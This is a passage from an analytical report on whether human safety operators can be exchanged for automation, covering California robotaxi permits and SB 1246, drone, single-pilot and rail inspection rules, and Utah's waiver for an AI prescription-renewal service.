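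Under existing rules, a company automatically loses its CPUC permission when the DMV suspends its permit. The proposed decision would let staff restore that permission once the company has its DMV permit back and shows that it has fixed the cause of the suspension. The California Airports Council wanted any company returning to a pilot after a suspension to use safety drivers, but the proposed decision would not require this.

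Companies entering the programmes must also attest to 30 days of operation on the road before they carry passengers. Los Angeles's transport department wanted companies to attest again for some changes, such as a move onto freeways. Waymo replied that the rule was meant for newcomers, and the commissioner agreed. That seems reasonable as long as the DMV keeps requiring supervised miles in each new domain. Otherwise, a company could start driving on freeways at 65 miles per hour with experience only on city streets.

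### Cruise's permits and their loss

The best-known failure of the staged system involved Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. Cruise applied for driverless deployment in November 2021, according to the CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status*. TaxiPoint's *Fully Autonomous Fare Paying Taxis Arrive* reports that Cruise's first permit covered only 30 cars on selected San Francisco streets, at no more than 30 miles per hour, between 10pm and 6am and not in heavy rain or fog. On 10 August 2023, the commissioners voted to let both Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides across the city at any hour.

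On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, which also ended its paid driverless service, but left in place its permit to test with a safety driver. The DMV had concluded that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. It based the second finding partly on its account that Cruise had at first shown officials a video that ended before the dragging, which Cruise disputed. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

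More miles would probably not have exposed this fault. Cruise had already driven several million miles without anyone aboard, perhaps a hundred times the 50,000 that the 2026 rules require. The car made its mistake after a collision, and collisions are rare. Supervised testing is especially poor at exposing this kind of fault, because a safety driver who hits someone stops the car and gets out to look, so nobody learns what the software would have done next.

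The same applies to cars that block the road. Before the August vote, San Francisco's fire department had complained that driverless cars were getting in the way of its crews. When a safety driver is aboard, a car that gets stuck is a minor nuisance because the driver can move it. The fault becomes serious only after the driver is gone, and by then the company has the permit that the supervised miles were meant to justify.

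The company also supplied the evidence at each stage, even when a safety driver was in the car, because the driver worked for the company. A regulator who relies on company reports needs some way to find out when they are incomplete.

The 2026 rules address several of these gaps. Companies must report each time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and needs a person to retrieve or drive it. Emergency officials can order fleets out of an area, and the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes. The safety case must cover how the company reports a crash to outsiders and supports the people involved. A defender of staged permits could fairly say that a trial should work this way, with new evidence leading to new conditions. But the woman under the car had not agreed to be part of a trial, and the stages are supposed to limit harm to the public while the evidence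 is gathered.

A court has since reviewed the August 2023 decision as it applied to Waymo. Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion in Issuing a Driverless AV Deployment*, a law firm's note on the appeal, reports that the permit stood because Waymo's application met the requirements the CPUC had set earlier. The ruling does not settle whether those requirements called for the right evidence.

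### When someone else wants the person there

In California, a regulator decides when a vehicle may operate without a safety driver. Elsewhere, the safety driver may be there because the company, a supplier or the legislature wants one, and then better test results may not be enough to remove the driver.

When Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, an employee sat in the front passenger seat as a monitor. Monitors could tell the car to stop, which could help if it was behaving oddly, but with no wheel or pedals in front of them they were poorly placed to swerve around a child. Texas didn't require monitors, so Tesla could remove them on its own, and in January 2026 it began to offer some rides without one. A Texas law passed in 2025 added a state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles but did not require companies to put a person in them.

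Tesla's cars in California have had someone in the driver's seat. The state's definition of an autonomous vehicle excludes driver assistance that a person must constantly monitor, so a Tesla with a supervising driver counts as an ordinary hired car. In The Rideshare Guy's *The Driverless Digest*, the CPUC official Pat Tsen explains why the commission doesn't treat the service as autonomous. Keeping the driver lets Tesla charge for rides immediately, without the autonomous vehicle permits. But Tesla can't remove the driver without starting on those permits, and in July 2026 it was still not among the companies with CPUC driverless deployment permits.

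New York state law requires a safety driver, however well a company's tests go. In August 2025, New York City gave Waymo its first permit to test there, for up to eight cars in Manhattan and Downtown Brooklyn, with a trained specialist behind the wheel. The city later extended the permit into 2026. In February 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal to allow limited driverless services outside the city. Having a specialist in the car allowed Waymo to test and to map the streets, but gave it no route to a driverless service. A trial under such a law can still produce useful data, but no result can end the requirement, so in that respect New York's condition looks less like a stage toward driverless service than California's does.

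Aurora's case is odder. It began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025 and announced success, but within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat. Aurora said the trucks could drive safely without the observer, and that Paccar, which built them, had asked for one because they contained prototype parts. No regulator had asked for the change, and no crash had prompted it. A manufacturer may have good reason to worry about its parts, or about its reputation and liability, but outsiders can't tell from Aurora's explanation which mattered more.

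The observer may limit how long a truck can run, even if they never touch the wheel. Federal rules generally limit truckers to 11 hours of driving in a shift, and much of the appeal of a driverless truck is that it can keep going. Overdrive's *Teamsters vow fight after California clears road for autonomous trucks* links to an article on whether those limits apply to Aurora's observer on a 1,000-mile route. If they do, the truck must stop while the observer rests or carry a replacement. Aurora planned to drop the observer during 2026 by switching to trucks from another manufacturer, International, which would involve no new finding about how well the software drives.

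Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 tries to settle the person's role in advance. It distinguishes a vehicle with a "user-in-charge", who must be ready to take over when the system asks, from one with no user-in-charge, for which a licensed operator is responsible. While the car is driving itself, the user-in-charge is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives, but they remain responsible for matters such as insurance and for driving properly once they have taken over. This makes it harder to use the person in the seat as what Elish called a moral crumple zone. The Act also ties authorisation to a vehicle being at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, whereas California's rules start from miles driven.

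Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but most of this system is not yet operating. The government planned to allow pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026 and to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. Much will depend on how officials measure a careful and competent driver, which the Act leaves to later guidance.

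## What happened when legislatures bargained over human operators?

Britain's Parliament settled the role of the person in the car before most driverless services had started. California's legislators took up the question after robotaxis were already on the streets, and they debated it in one bill after another. Until 2025 the main dispute was over keeping an operator inside the vehicle. In 2026 it shifted to SB 1246, which concerned the people who assist driverless cars remotely and those who go out to stranded ones.

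### Bills to keep an operator on board

California's legislature passed two very similar bills, AB 316 in 2023 and AB 2286 in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. AB 2286 would have required a human safety operator inside any autonomous vehicle of 10,001 pounds or more on the state's roads.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), an analysis written for legislators, quotes Newsom's reasons. In 2023 he called the bill unnecessary because "existing law provides sufficient authority to create the appropriate regulatory framework". That left the question to the DMV, which eventually required a safety driver only for the first stage of truck testing. In 2024 he complained that "my office offered multiple rounds of suggested amendments, which were unfortunately not accepted". So the two sides negotiated over a human presence requirement and failed to agree. The quotation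 doesn't include the amendments' terms. They might, for example, have put a time limit on the requirement or exempted some trucks.

Assemblymember Aguiar-Curry, who wrote both bills, tried again in 2025 with AB 33, which would have barred autonomous vehicles from delivering goods to homes or businesses without a human operator. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* records that a senator had it moved to the inactive file that September, and it was still there in June 2026. CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* (2026) reports that two months later the Teamsters' California branch sued over the rules that let trucks run with no one on board.

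One bill on collective bargaining did become law. AB 96 of 2023 requires public transit agencies to notify the union if autonomous vehicles would affect its members and to begin bargaining within a set time, but it leaves the outcome to the two sides.

### How SB 1246 changed

Senator Dave Cortese wrote SB 1246, and the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) sponsored it. Their main example was a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. According to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. Firefighters added that driverless vehicles had interfered with more than 70 fire or medical scenes in the city in 2023.

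The union makes a strong safety case that someone must be available to answer the phone and someone to move the car. Its case is weaker on how many people that takes, the point on which the first version of the bill was most specific. That version covered remote drivers, remote assistants and "local incident technicians", who go to the scene on the company's behalf.

| | 24 March text | Amendments of 14 May | Signed text |
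|---|---|---|---|
| Remote staff | One for every three robotaxis | One for every five | Enough to respond immediately |
| Technicians | On the scene within 10 minutes | Within 20 minutes, 90% of the time | Must leave immediately, with DMV guidelines on arrival times |
| Driving licence | Californian, for all three jobs | No change | Valid in California, for remote drivers only |
| Must work in the US | All three jobs | No change | Remote drivers only |

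The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) lists the May changes to the ratio and arrival time as the author's own amendments. Four days later, the bill's text required the DMV to set maximum arrival times.

The Assembly's transportation committee then advised Cortese to drop the ratio. It argued in its analysis that the cars would improve, that research suggested higher ratios were still safe, and that legislators should first see how companies handled the new 30-second limit for answering emergency officials. Cortese had probably agreed to the change before the committee's hearing on 22 June, because the text of 15 June already had no ratio and required only enough staff to respond immediately to all calls and incidents.

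Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026, and its requirements start on 1 July 2028. The signed text excuses a slow remote response if a wider telecommunications failure outside the company's control cuts off the car. A long blackout could well cause such a failure. Otherwise, if read literally, the law would require nearly one person per car, because the company would have to respond immediately to every car in a fleet-wide breakdown. The DMV will presumably read it less strictly, but the law sets no number, so nobody can yet tell how many people a company must employ.

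The May amendments added another rule, that a contractor supplying outside technicians must employ at least 50 of them. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance called this "seemingly arbitrary, at least as it relates to public safety", because a small towing firm nearby might reach a stranded car sooner. The committee also noted that the rule would encourage employment where the cars operate, and that it helps if technicians know the vehicles. The signed law keeps the minimum but lets contractors use towing companies that already work with the police or other public agencies.

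Cities can sue for up to $5,000 when a company fails to send a technician, and for up to $10,000 for each vehicle that obstructs an emergency for over 30 minutes after an official asks for a technician. Companies must record their response times, and the DMV will publish quarterly figures for each company. These rules are closer to a performance standard than the March version was, at least for technicians, because they measure how soon help arrives. The penalties do not cover the duty to have enough remote staff, which the DMV has to enforce through permits.

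### What a ratio costs and what it buys

The hourly cost of staffing each car is the hourly cost of a remote worker divided by the number of cars that worker looks after. The amendment of 14 May raised that number from three to five. Assuming a worker costs $30 an hour, this cut the staffing cost per car by 40%, from $10 an hour to $6.

Waymo has far fewer staff per car. In *Advice, not control* (2026), it reported one assistant for every 43 cars, which would cost 70 cents per vehicle-hour at the same assumed wage. But not every car is on the road at once, and Waymo withheld its operator-to-vehicle ratio as confidential in its letter to Senator Markey. If half of its 3,000 cars are on the road at any time, each of the 70 assistants on duty covers about 21 of them.

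Waymo provides about 400,000 rides a week. If half its cars are on the road at any given time, each ride uses 0.63 vehicle-hours, including time spent waiting and driving empty.

| Staffing, at $30 an hour | Cost per vehicle-hour | Cost per ride |
|---|---|---|
| An operator in every vehicle | $30.00 | $18.90 |
| One remote worker for three cars | $10.00 | $6.30 |
| One remote worker for five cars | $6.00 | $3.78 |
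| 70 remote workers for 1,500 cars | $1.40 | $0.88 |

These figures help explain why the companies resisted and what a union could gain. Filling one post around the clock takes about 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, so staffing 1,500 cars would provide about 2,100 jobs at one operator per three cars and 1,260 at one per five, compared with under 300 now. SB 1246 would have applied the ratio only in California, so fewer jobs were at stake in that bill.

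The Assembly's transportation committee cited a study by Bogg and Birrell on how many vehicles one person can supervise. Supervisors did best with five and could handle up to nine for short periods. With only three, they tended to mistake normal driving for a problem and take over unnecessarily. On this evidence, the March ratio might have been less safe than the May one. But the study tested people who watch vehicles continuously. Waymo's assistants respond to requests from cars and don't watch any particular one, so the study doesn't show how many assistants are needed.

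For staff who answer requests, the hard case is a breakdown in which every car needs help at once. If each operator covers *k* cars and each request takes *t* minutes, the last car is free after about *k* × *t* minutes. At two minutes per request, that is about 6 minutes with one operator for every three cars, 10 with one for every five, and 43 with one for every 21. Like a fire brigade, most of the extra staff would have little to do on an ordinary day, and legislators could reasonably disagree about whether protection against such a breakdown is worth $3 to $5 a ride.

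The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) that the ratio was not tied to any measure of performance, such as how many requests for help the cars make per hour or mile. That is a fair criticism of the bill, but all seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene, so legislators could hardly base a rule on that figure.

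The foundation also thought it made no sense to require arrival within 10 minutes regardless of distance and traffic. Other opponents pointed to a stretch of highway with more than 60 miles between exits. Cortese eventually conceded this point, and the DMV's guidelines must take location and road conditions into account. The cities argued that some rule was needed. *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (Conklin, 2026), by a lobbyist for California's cities, notes that companies previously had no duty to send anyone to the scene, so local emergency crews could end up moving the cars at public expense.

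The foundation also objected that the bill would interrupt the DMV's work on new rules, which had already taken two years. The industry's trade association asked legislators to wait as well. Supporters answered that the December blackout had already shown the existing rules to be inadequate. The 2028 start date gives the DMV's rules about two years to operate first. That is much of what the industry wanted, although the committee papers don't describe the date as a concession.

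### Assistants in the Philippines

At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo revealed that some of its remote assistants worked in the Philippines. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half work there and the rest work in Arizona and Michigan. Senator Markey later asked the federal road safety agency to investigate the industry's use of remote staff. Another member of Congress had already asked the Transportation Department to look into Waymo's overseas staff, citing road safety and national security, according to The Star.

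Waymo said in its defence that its assistants only give advice, usually within seconds, and that the car can reject it. A signal takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an American centre, and 250 milliseconds from abroad. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) replied that the delay from abroad is two-thirds longer. The extra tenth of a second matters if someone is steering, since a car at 30 miles per hour covers over four feet in that time, but it matters little when the exchange takes several seconds. Markey's report acknowledges that no research has identified a dangerous delay for assistants.

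His office had a stronger reply to Waymo's claim that cars can reject bad advice. A Waymo car had illegally passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it wrong information. His office also objected in the report that Waymo's overseas assistants have Philippine driving licences and have not passed an American test. Waymo said it trained them in local road rules. Knowledge of those rules seems a more serious concern than the delay, although the report does not specify whether the assistant in the school bus case had an American licence.

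SEIU made a different argument in Sacramento. According to the Assembly's transportation committee, the union maintained that because autonomous vehicles replace American workers, the new jobs they create should be in the United States. The number of jobs is modest, since half of 70 posts, filled around the clock, comes to about 150 jobs. Requiring a Californian licence would also have been an odd way to protect American workers, since, as the committee pointed out, only residents of the state can get one. Waymo's staff in Arizona and Michigan would have been ineligible, as would those at its two Philippine centres.

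By September, the location rule covered only remote drivers, who had to work in the United States. That limit fits the evidence on delay fairly well. Of the seven companies that Markey questioned, however, only Waymo had remote staff abroad, and they are assistants, not drivers, so the rule wouldn't bring any of those companies' jobs back. Waymo's American team can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but by February 2026 it had never done so outside training. With present staffing, the rule is a nominal condition, though it could stop a company from moving remote driving overseas later.

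The legislature's findings at the start of the signed law still state that, for public safety, anyone "providing remote input" to an autonomous vehicle must be in the United States. That description fits assistants, but the binding part of the law lets companies employ them anywhere.

### What the committee papers establish

The papers show that legislators negotiated over the number, location and qualifications of the people required. They identify the union behind the bill, record Cortese's retreat from one vehicle per operator to three, and give the Assembly's reasons for removing the ratio. They do not show what, if anything, Cortese received in return. The industry's trade association still opposed the bill in June, after the May amendments, and Waymo was not on the published lists of opponents.

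Legislators may instead have been correcting rules that wouldn't work. The 10-minute deadline fits this reading well, because it was plainly impossible to meet on some highways. The move from three cars to five is harder to judge. Bogg and Birrell's supervisors did best with five, but the Appropriations addendum gives no reason for the change, so the number could have come from the research or from a compromise. The 50-technician minimum is the clearest sign of an interest in jobs, but one committee's comment on the rule's effect doesn't prove why its author wanted it.

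SB 1246 also differs from the DMV's permits in that it gave companies no new permission. They could already run driverless cars, and the bill mainly changed the terms on which they could continue. One provision does link staffing to wider operation. The DMV may not renew a robotaxi permit or extend it to a wider domain unless the company itself certifies that it meets its emergency response duties, which from 2028 will include having enough remote staff.

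### Blocked bills in other states

In much of the country the unions had a stronger bargaining position, because driverless services needed new laws and the unions only had to stop those laws from passing. In *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls*, Williams (2026) reported in May that labour groups tied to the Teamsters and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, had blocked proposals in at least eight states that year, including New York, Virginia, Oregon and Maryland. Pluribus News' *Teamsters pump the brakes on autonomous vehicle bills* (2026) adds Minnesota, Missouri and Washington to the states where the Teamsters helped defeat bills. Other factors may also have contributed to these defeats, but two news organisations and the unions themselves thought union opposition had made a difference.

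A Teamsters spokesperson told Williams that the union would try to block any dangerous bill without "human operator requirements" and a right for local communities to set their own rules. If the operator has to be in the vehicle, the operator requirement is close to a refusal. At $30 per vehicle-hour, the operator would cost three times as much as staffing under SB 1246's strictest ratio and remove most of the saving that makes a driverless service attractive. A company that still needs safety drivers for testing could accept the same requirement at little extra cost, at least for a while.

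Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026) lists three arguments in the campaign: job losses, road safety and local control. The unions were open about the first. "This fight is for our livelihoods and our families", an Illinois delivery driver said in a Teamsters statement (2026). The safety argument may still be sound, but a safety requirement could end once the vehicles had a good enough record, while the threat to jobs would grow as that record improved.

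The defeats may not last. *Bill aims to study how self-driving vehicles can be integrated* (Malevska, 2026) reports that Illinois lawmakers could return to a bill that would allow tests of self-driving vehicles and examine their use in public transit. Industry supporters are also trying to avoid negotiating with each state. Vince Fong, a Republican congressman from California, has sought a federal law to override state requirements for a driver in commercial vehicles (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026). Such a law would stop states from requiring an operator in the cab, regardless of what their unions and truck developers had agreed.

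## Has the same exchange been accepted or refused in aviation and rail?

Aviation and rail rules usually already require a person. Anyone who wants to remove that person generally has to show that the alternative is at least as safe, a standard known as equivalent safety. This can be harder than logging a set number of miles, because the applicant has to work out what the person was doing and show that something else will do it.

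### Drones flown out of sight

US rules for small commercial drones require the pilot to keep the aircraft in sight unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver. Operators who wanted to fly further at first relied mostly on visual observers, people posted along the route who watch the sky and warn the pilot of approaching aircraft. An observer can help prevent a collision with a low-flying plane or helicopter, the accident people worry about most. But if each observer can watch two miles of a route, a ten-mile delivery needs five of them, which costs $150 per hour of flying if each is paid $30 an hour. Operators want the waiver so they can fly further, but the cost of observers rises with distance.

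Companies therefore offered detection technology in place of observers. In 2023 the FAA began letting a few of them, including UPS and Zipline, deliver packages beyond the pilot's sight without observers. Amazon followed in 2024, after showing inspectors that its drones could avoid a real plane, helicopter and hot-air balloon. That demonstration did test the observer's job, but it takes about 300 encounters without a miss to show with 95% confidence that a system misses fewer than one aircraft in 100.

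The FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations* describes the agency's policy since 2012 as "phased, incremental". One test programme ran from 2017 to 2020, and a second ended its first phase in 2025. The next phase will cover airports, controlled airspace and flights across borders, according to *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (Daleo, 2026). Cautious, staged testing explains this history well enough without assuming a bargain.

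The FAA now wants a general rule, Part 108, to make such flights routine. It published a proposal in August 2025, nearly 11 months late, and then missed Congress's deadline of 7 December 2026 for the final version, as Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. On 8 December the text was still with the White House office that reviews regulations, which had received it on 10 July.

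The most disputed part of the proposal would require crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to give way to drones in some circumstances. An observer can see these aircraft, but a drone can't detect them as easily as those that broadcast. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, lists exceptions for aircraft using airports or heliports, flying in the busier classes of controlled airspace, or flying over the most densely populated areas. Elsewhere, the rule would partly replace the observer with a duty on other pilots, who may struggle to spot a small drone in time to yield.

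AOPA, which represents private pilots, wants drones to be able to detect and avoid every aircraft, whatever equipment it carries. That would come closer to equivalent safety than the FAA's proposal does. The FAA reopened comments on this question in January 2026, so the final rule may differ from the proposal.

### One pilot in the cruise

EU rules require two pilots at the controls of commercial jets and of any other airliner with more than nine passenger seats, according to EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. Travel Tomorrow reports that Airbus and Dassault applied to the agency between 2019 and 2022 for approval of large aircraft in which one pilot could leave the cockpit to rest during the cruise, but both would be there for take-off and landing.

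A pilot already flies alone while a colleague visits the toilet or takes a nap of up to 45 minutes in the cockpit. Under the proposal, a pilot would fly alone for two to two and a half hours at a time. The aim is to use fewer pilots on long-haul flights, which often carry extra pilots so that everyone can rest. But allowing longer solo periods would save airlines little unless regulators also extended the hours that two pilots may work, and a study for EASA found no sign that they planned to.

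That study, by Dutch and German aerospace researchers, used interviews, a large survey and two simulator experiments to compare the arrangement with a normal crew. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) identifies several things the second pilot does that nobody yet knows how to replace.

A second pilot can check the other's decisions. In one simulated emergency, the pilot flying alone made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport and corrected it only after the resting pilot returned and they worked through the decision together. Software could check some predictable tasks, but the researchers found no substitute for a colleague's judgement for the rest.

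Another is noticing that the first pilot has fallen ill. In an earlier simulation, colleagues took 90 seconds on average to detect incapacitation. They can see sweating or a change in skin colour, and can ask a question and judge the answer. Cameras, eye trackers and heart monitors are not yet as reliable, especially when the pilot is only partly impaired. A program that looks for illogical commands is little help during a long cruise when the pilot gives no commands.

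The resting pilot is also a poor backup just after waking, because grogginess can last up to 35 minutes. The experimental procedure barred the woken pilot from acting or joining in decisions for 15 minutes, and most crews in one experiment found this hard to obey. If the cabin suddenly lost pressure at 35,000 feet, the sleeper might have only 15 seconds to wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask. The lone pilot would also have to stay strapped in for the whole rest period, though healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet visits on average.

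Some results were more favourable. Crews dealt with an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a rest period. But the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, and few crews took part.

The researchers concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is a weaker finding than that one-pilot cruising is dangerous. The manufacturers had not supplied details of the cockpit systems meant to support a lone pilot, so nobody could estimate how well those systems would work against several of the risks. Because the applicant has to prove its case, missing information counts against it. By contrast, the robotaxi companies kept their permits after declining to tell Senator Markey how often their remote assistants intervene.

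EASA accepted the conclusion, using today's cockpit as the reference. It will now concentrate on new cockpit technology for two-pilot flights, and any later cut in crew depends on first showing that the technology is beneficial on those flights. Goytia (2025), in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, reports that the agency had already postponed its decision from 2027. EASA has refused the exchange for now but left manufacturers a way to try again.

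Testing with two pilots allows a useful comparison that testing with a safety driver often does not. A monitor meant to detect a drowsy pilot can be compared with the judgement of the colleague in the next seat. The comparison would still not show how a lone pilot copes with an emergency, because the colleague would step in.

The pilots' unions oppose reopening the question. *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, a statement published by the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) on 6 December 2026, announces that cabin crew, controllers and other aviation workers are joining the pilots' campaign. The federation's members resolved in 2024 to oppose one-pilot cruising and any later cut in crew requirements. Jason Ambrosi, who leads the largest North American pilots' union, argues that two pilots check each other's work, share the load in an emergency and can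 take over if one is incapacitated. The study supports him on all three points. But the resolution includes no condition under which the unions would accept a smaller crew, so it would still apply if a future cockpit passed EASA's test.

Fatigue complicates both sides' arguments, because two pilots on duty may not both be awake. In a survey commissioned by the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, 76% of 7,200 pilots said they had had a microsleep on duty in the previous month, according to The Brussels Times' *Three-quarters of European pilots report cockpit microsleeps, survey finds* (2026). The manufacturers can argue that pilots need more chances to sleep properly, while the unions can answer that a tired pilot shouldn't be alone.

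### Fewer inspectors on the track

In the US, inspectors must look over most busy railway track twice a week. In April 2025 the Association of American Railroads, the freight industry's trade group, asked to reduce this to twice a month. In return, railroads would run an automated measuring system over the track every month. On 5 December 2025 the Federal Railroad Administration (2025) allowed railroads to reduce the inspections to once a week.

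The automated system measures the track's geometry, such as the distance between the rails, their alignment and their relative height. It can find small deviations that an inspector would miss, but it can't detect a loose bolt or a cracked joint. The track workers' union, the BMWED, says the system can detect only 26% of track defects and the other 74% need a human, according to Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026). The union's figure doesn't show which defects cause the most derailments, so it can't be used to determine how much safety either method provides.

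For defects that only a person can find, the effect of fewer inspections is fairly easy to calculate. If visits are *T* days apart and an inspector has a chance *q* of spotting a given defect on each visit, the average time from the defect's appearance to its discovery is

*T* × (1/*q* − 1/2)

| Visual inspections | Average delay if inspectors spot every defect | Average delay if they spot half on each visit |
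|---|---|---|
| Twice a week (existing rule) | 1.8 days | 5.3 days |
| Once a week (granted) | 3.5 days | 10.5 days |
| Twice a month (requested) | 7.6 days | 22.8 days |

The FRA's decision therefore doubles the delay for these defects, and the railroads' request would have more than quadrupled it. Monthly measurements don't shorten that delay if the machine can't detect the defect. The overall result could still be safer if finding geometry faults earlier prevents more derailments than the extra delay causes.

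The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology* reports that, according to the railroads, tests by BNSF and Norfolk Southern showed that safety improved even when visual inspections were cut to twice a month. The FRA concluded more narrowly that the industry's test programmes, which began in 2018, showed "potential safety benefits" from greater use of inspection machines. Several railroads never cut visual inspections below the legal minimum during their tests, so their results could show that adding a machine helps, but not that it can safely replace a person.

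The waiver requires each group of lines to stay at or below 2 geometry defects per 100 miles tested, and at or below 0.1 of the more serious kind, which require trains to slow by at least two speed classes. If a group exceeds either limit, inspections go back to twice a week until it complies. One serious defect is enough to exceed the second limit on any group with less than 1,000 miles tested. The FRA refused the railroads' proposal for a grace period of two consecutive months before inspections reverted. It also required the railroads to protect trains from ordinary geometry defects within 24 hours, although they had asked for 72 hours to fix the defects.

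The waiver ties reduced human inspection to measured performance more closely than California's mileage thresholds do for driverless vehicles. But its limits count only what the machine can measure. If inspectors missed cracked joints because they came half as often, the defect figures would stay within the limits and the weekly schedule would continue. The FRA could still find out, because railroads must report every derailment on these lines within 24 hours and submit a monthly list of the defects found by each method. The agency can also pause the waiver even if a railroad has met every condition.

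The union's president claimed in *BMWED-IBT President Tony Cardwell Statement on Automated Track Inspection (ATI) Waiver Decision* (Cardwell, 2025) that the members had "forced those limits into place" by documenting what machines miss. He also said that the union supports automated measurement and objects only to using it to justify fewer inspections. The FRA's letter partly supports his claim, since it lists reduced inspection frequency as the commenters' most common concern. But it also gives technical reasons for the terms. Weekly inspection was the most common schedule in the test programmes, and the defect limits match those in an earlier waiver for BNSF.

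The timing of the waiver looks more political. The FRA refused Norfolk Southern a similar waiver in 2022, and an advisory group that met 11 times to review the tests gave up without reaching agreement. *FRA action opens door for increased automated track inspections* reports that the agency later proposed a rule to ensure that automated inspection would not eliminate jobs. The FRA presented its analysis of the test data in October 2023 and granted the industry's request two years later, under a new administration. Supporters of the request cited that administration's orders to reduce regulatory barriers. The evidence seems to have influenced the waiver's terms more than the decision to grant it.

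The waiver lasts five years, and the FRA plans to consider after the first year whether to cut inspections further, but it may have little useful data by then. Norfolk Southern's line through Altoona, Pennsylvania, came under the waiver only in August 2026, and the railroad told the Altoona Mirror that it had not reduced visual inspections in the region. The FRA warns in its letter that data from a railroad that has not reduced inspections cannot show that fewer inspections are safe. For the same reason, the two derailments near Altoona since August provide little evidence about the waiver's effects. CSX does intend to reduce its inspections, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *US railroad CSX plans to reduce human track inspections following government waiver* (2026), so its lines may provide a better test.

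### Does the standard make the person useful?

In the airliner case, the demand for equivalent safety produced good evidence that the second pilot is more than a nominal condition. The second pilot rarely changes the outcome of a flight, but only because serious errors and sudden illness are rare. The requirement should be judged by how often the second pilot helps when something does go wrong, and the researchers found specific ways in which a lone pilot would be worse off. They didn't measure the share of errors that a second pilot catches in ordinary service, though Air France 447 showed that some are missed.

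The standard also makes it much easier for a regulator to keep a person than for a company to remove one. In August 2026, a divided appeals court upheld the FRA's rule requiring two-person train crews, finding that the agency had reasonably justified its safety rationale, according to Law360's *Split 11th Circ. Upholds FRA's Train Crew Size Rule*. The agency did not have to prove how many accidents the second crew member prevents.

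Lawmakers can also set a standard so high that no method would meet it. An amendment published by the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee would bar any waiver of rail safety rules unless the substitute method detects every kind of defect the FRA recognises as unsafe. No track geometry system could meet that standard, even one that prevented more derailments than the inspectors it replaced. Inspectors on their own might also fail it, since some geometry faults are too small to see.

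A fairer comparison would measure the people as well as the machines. The FRA's waiver permits this by letting the agency compare its own inspectors' reports with the railroads'. If an FRA inspector finds 20 defects on a stretch of track and the railroad's inspector, working independently at about the same time, recorded 15 of them, the railroad's detection rate is roughly 75%. The true rate is probably lower, because some defects are hard for anyone to spot and both inspectors will have missed them.

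## How did physician review help an AI prescriber win and keep its permission in Utah?

Railroads had run automated inspection in test programmes for seven years before the FRA let them send inspectors out less often. Doctronic's proposal to Utah contained no comparable record of renewing prescriptions. It relied on a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth cases, co-written by the company's two founders, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time and its leading diagnosis matched 81% of the time. Diagnosing urgent-care patients is a different task from renewing a blood pressure drug, which requires checking whether anything has changed since the last prescription. The figures still seem to have helped Doctronic's case, since Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that they impressed Utah's Department of Commerce.

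The proposal also offered to have a physician approve every renewal at first, so the state could begin without having to trust the software. The published documents show that officials relied heavily on this offer once the programme was criticised, but not whether Utah would have refused permission without it.

### The terms

Utah's AI office can waive a rule only if the agency that regulates the activity also signs, in this case the state's licensing division. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* describes a series of reviews, including a meeting where officials and the applicant go through the draft agreement and "negotiate terms". The resulting contract, from October 2025, contains concessions on both sides.

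| | What Utah gave | What Doctronic accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribing | No enforcement of licensing rules against the chatbot's renewals | Existing prescriptions only, from a list of 192 drugs |
| Patient records | No duty to keep a medical record for each patient and make it available | Identity checks, a photo of the label or bottle, and a search of pharmacy records |
| Physicians | No discipline for merely being the named prescriber | Physicians to review renewals and take difficult cases |
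| Liability | Nothing: patients can still sue | Doctronic covers claims against the two state agencies |
| Duration | Twelve months, with a possible extension | Either side may end the agreement at any time |

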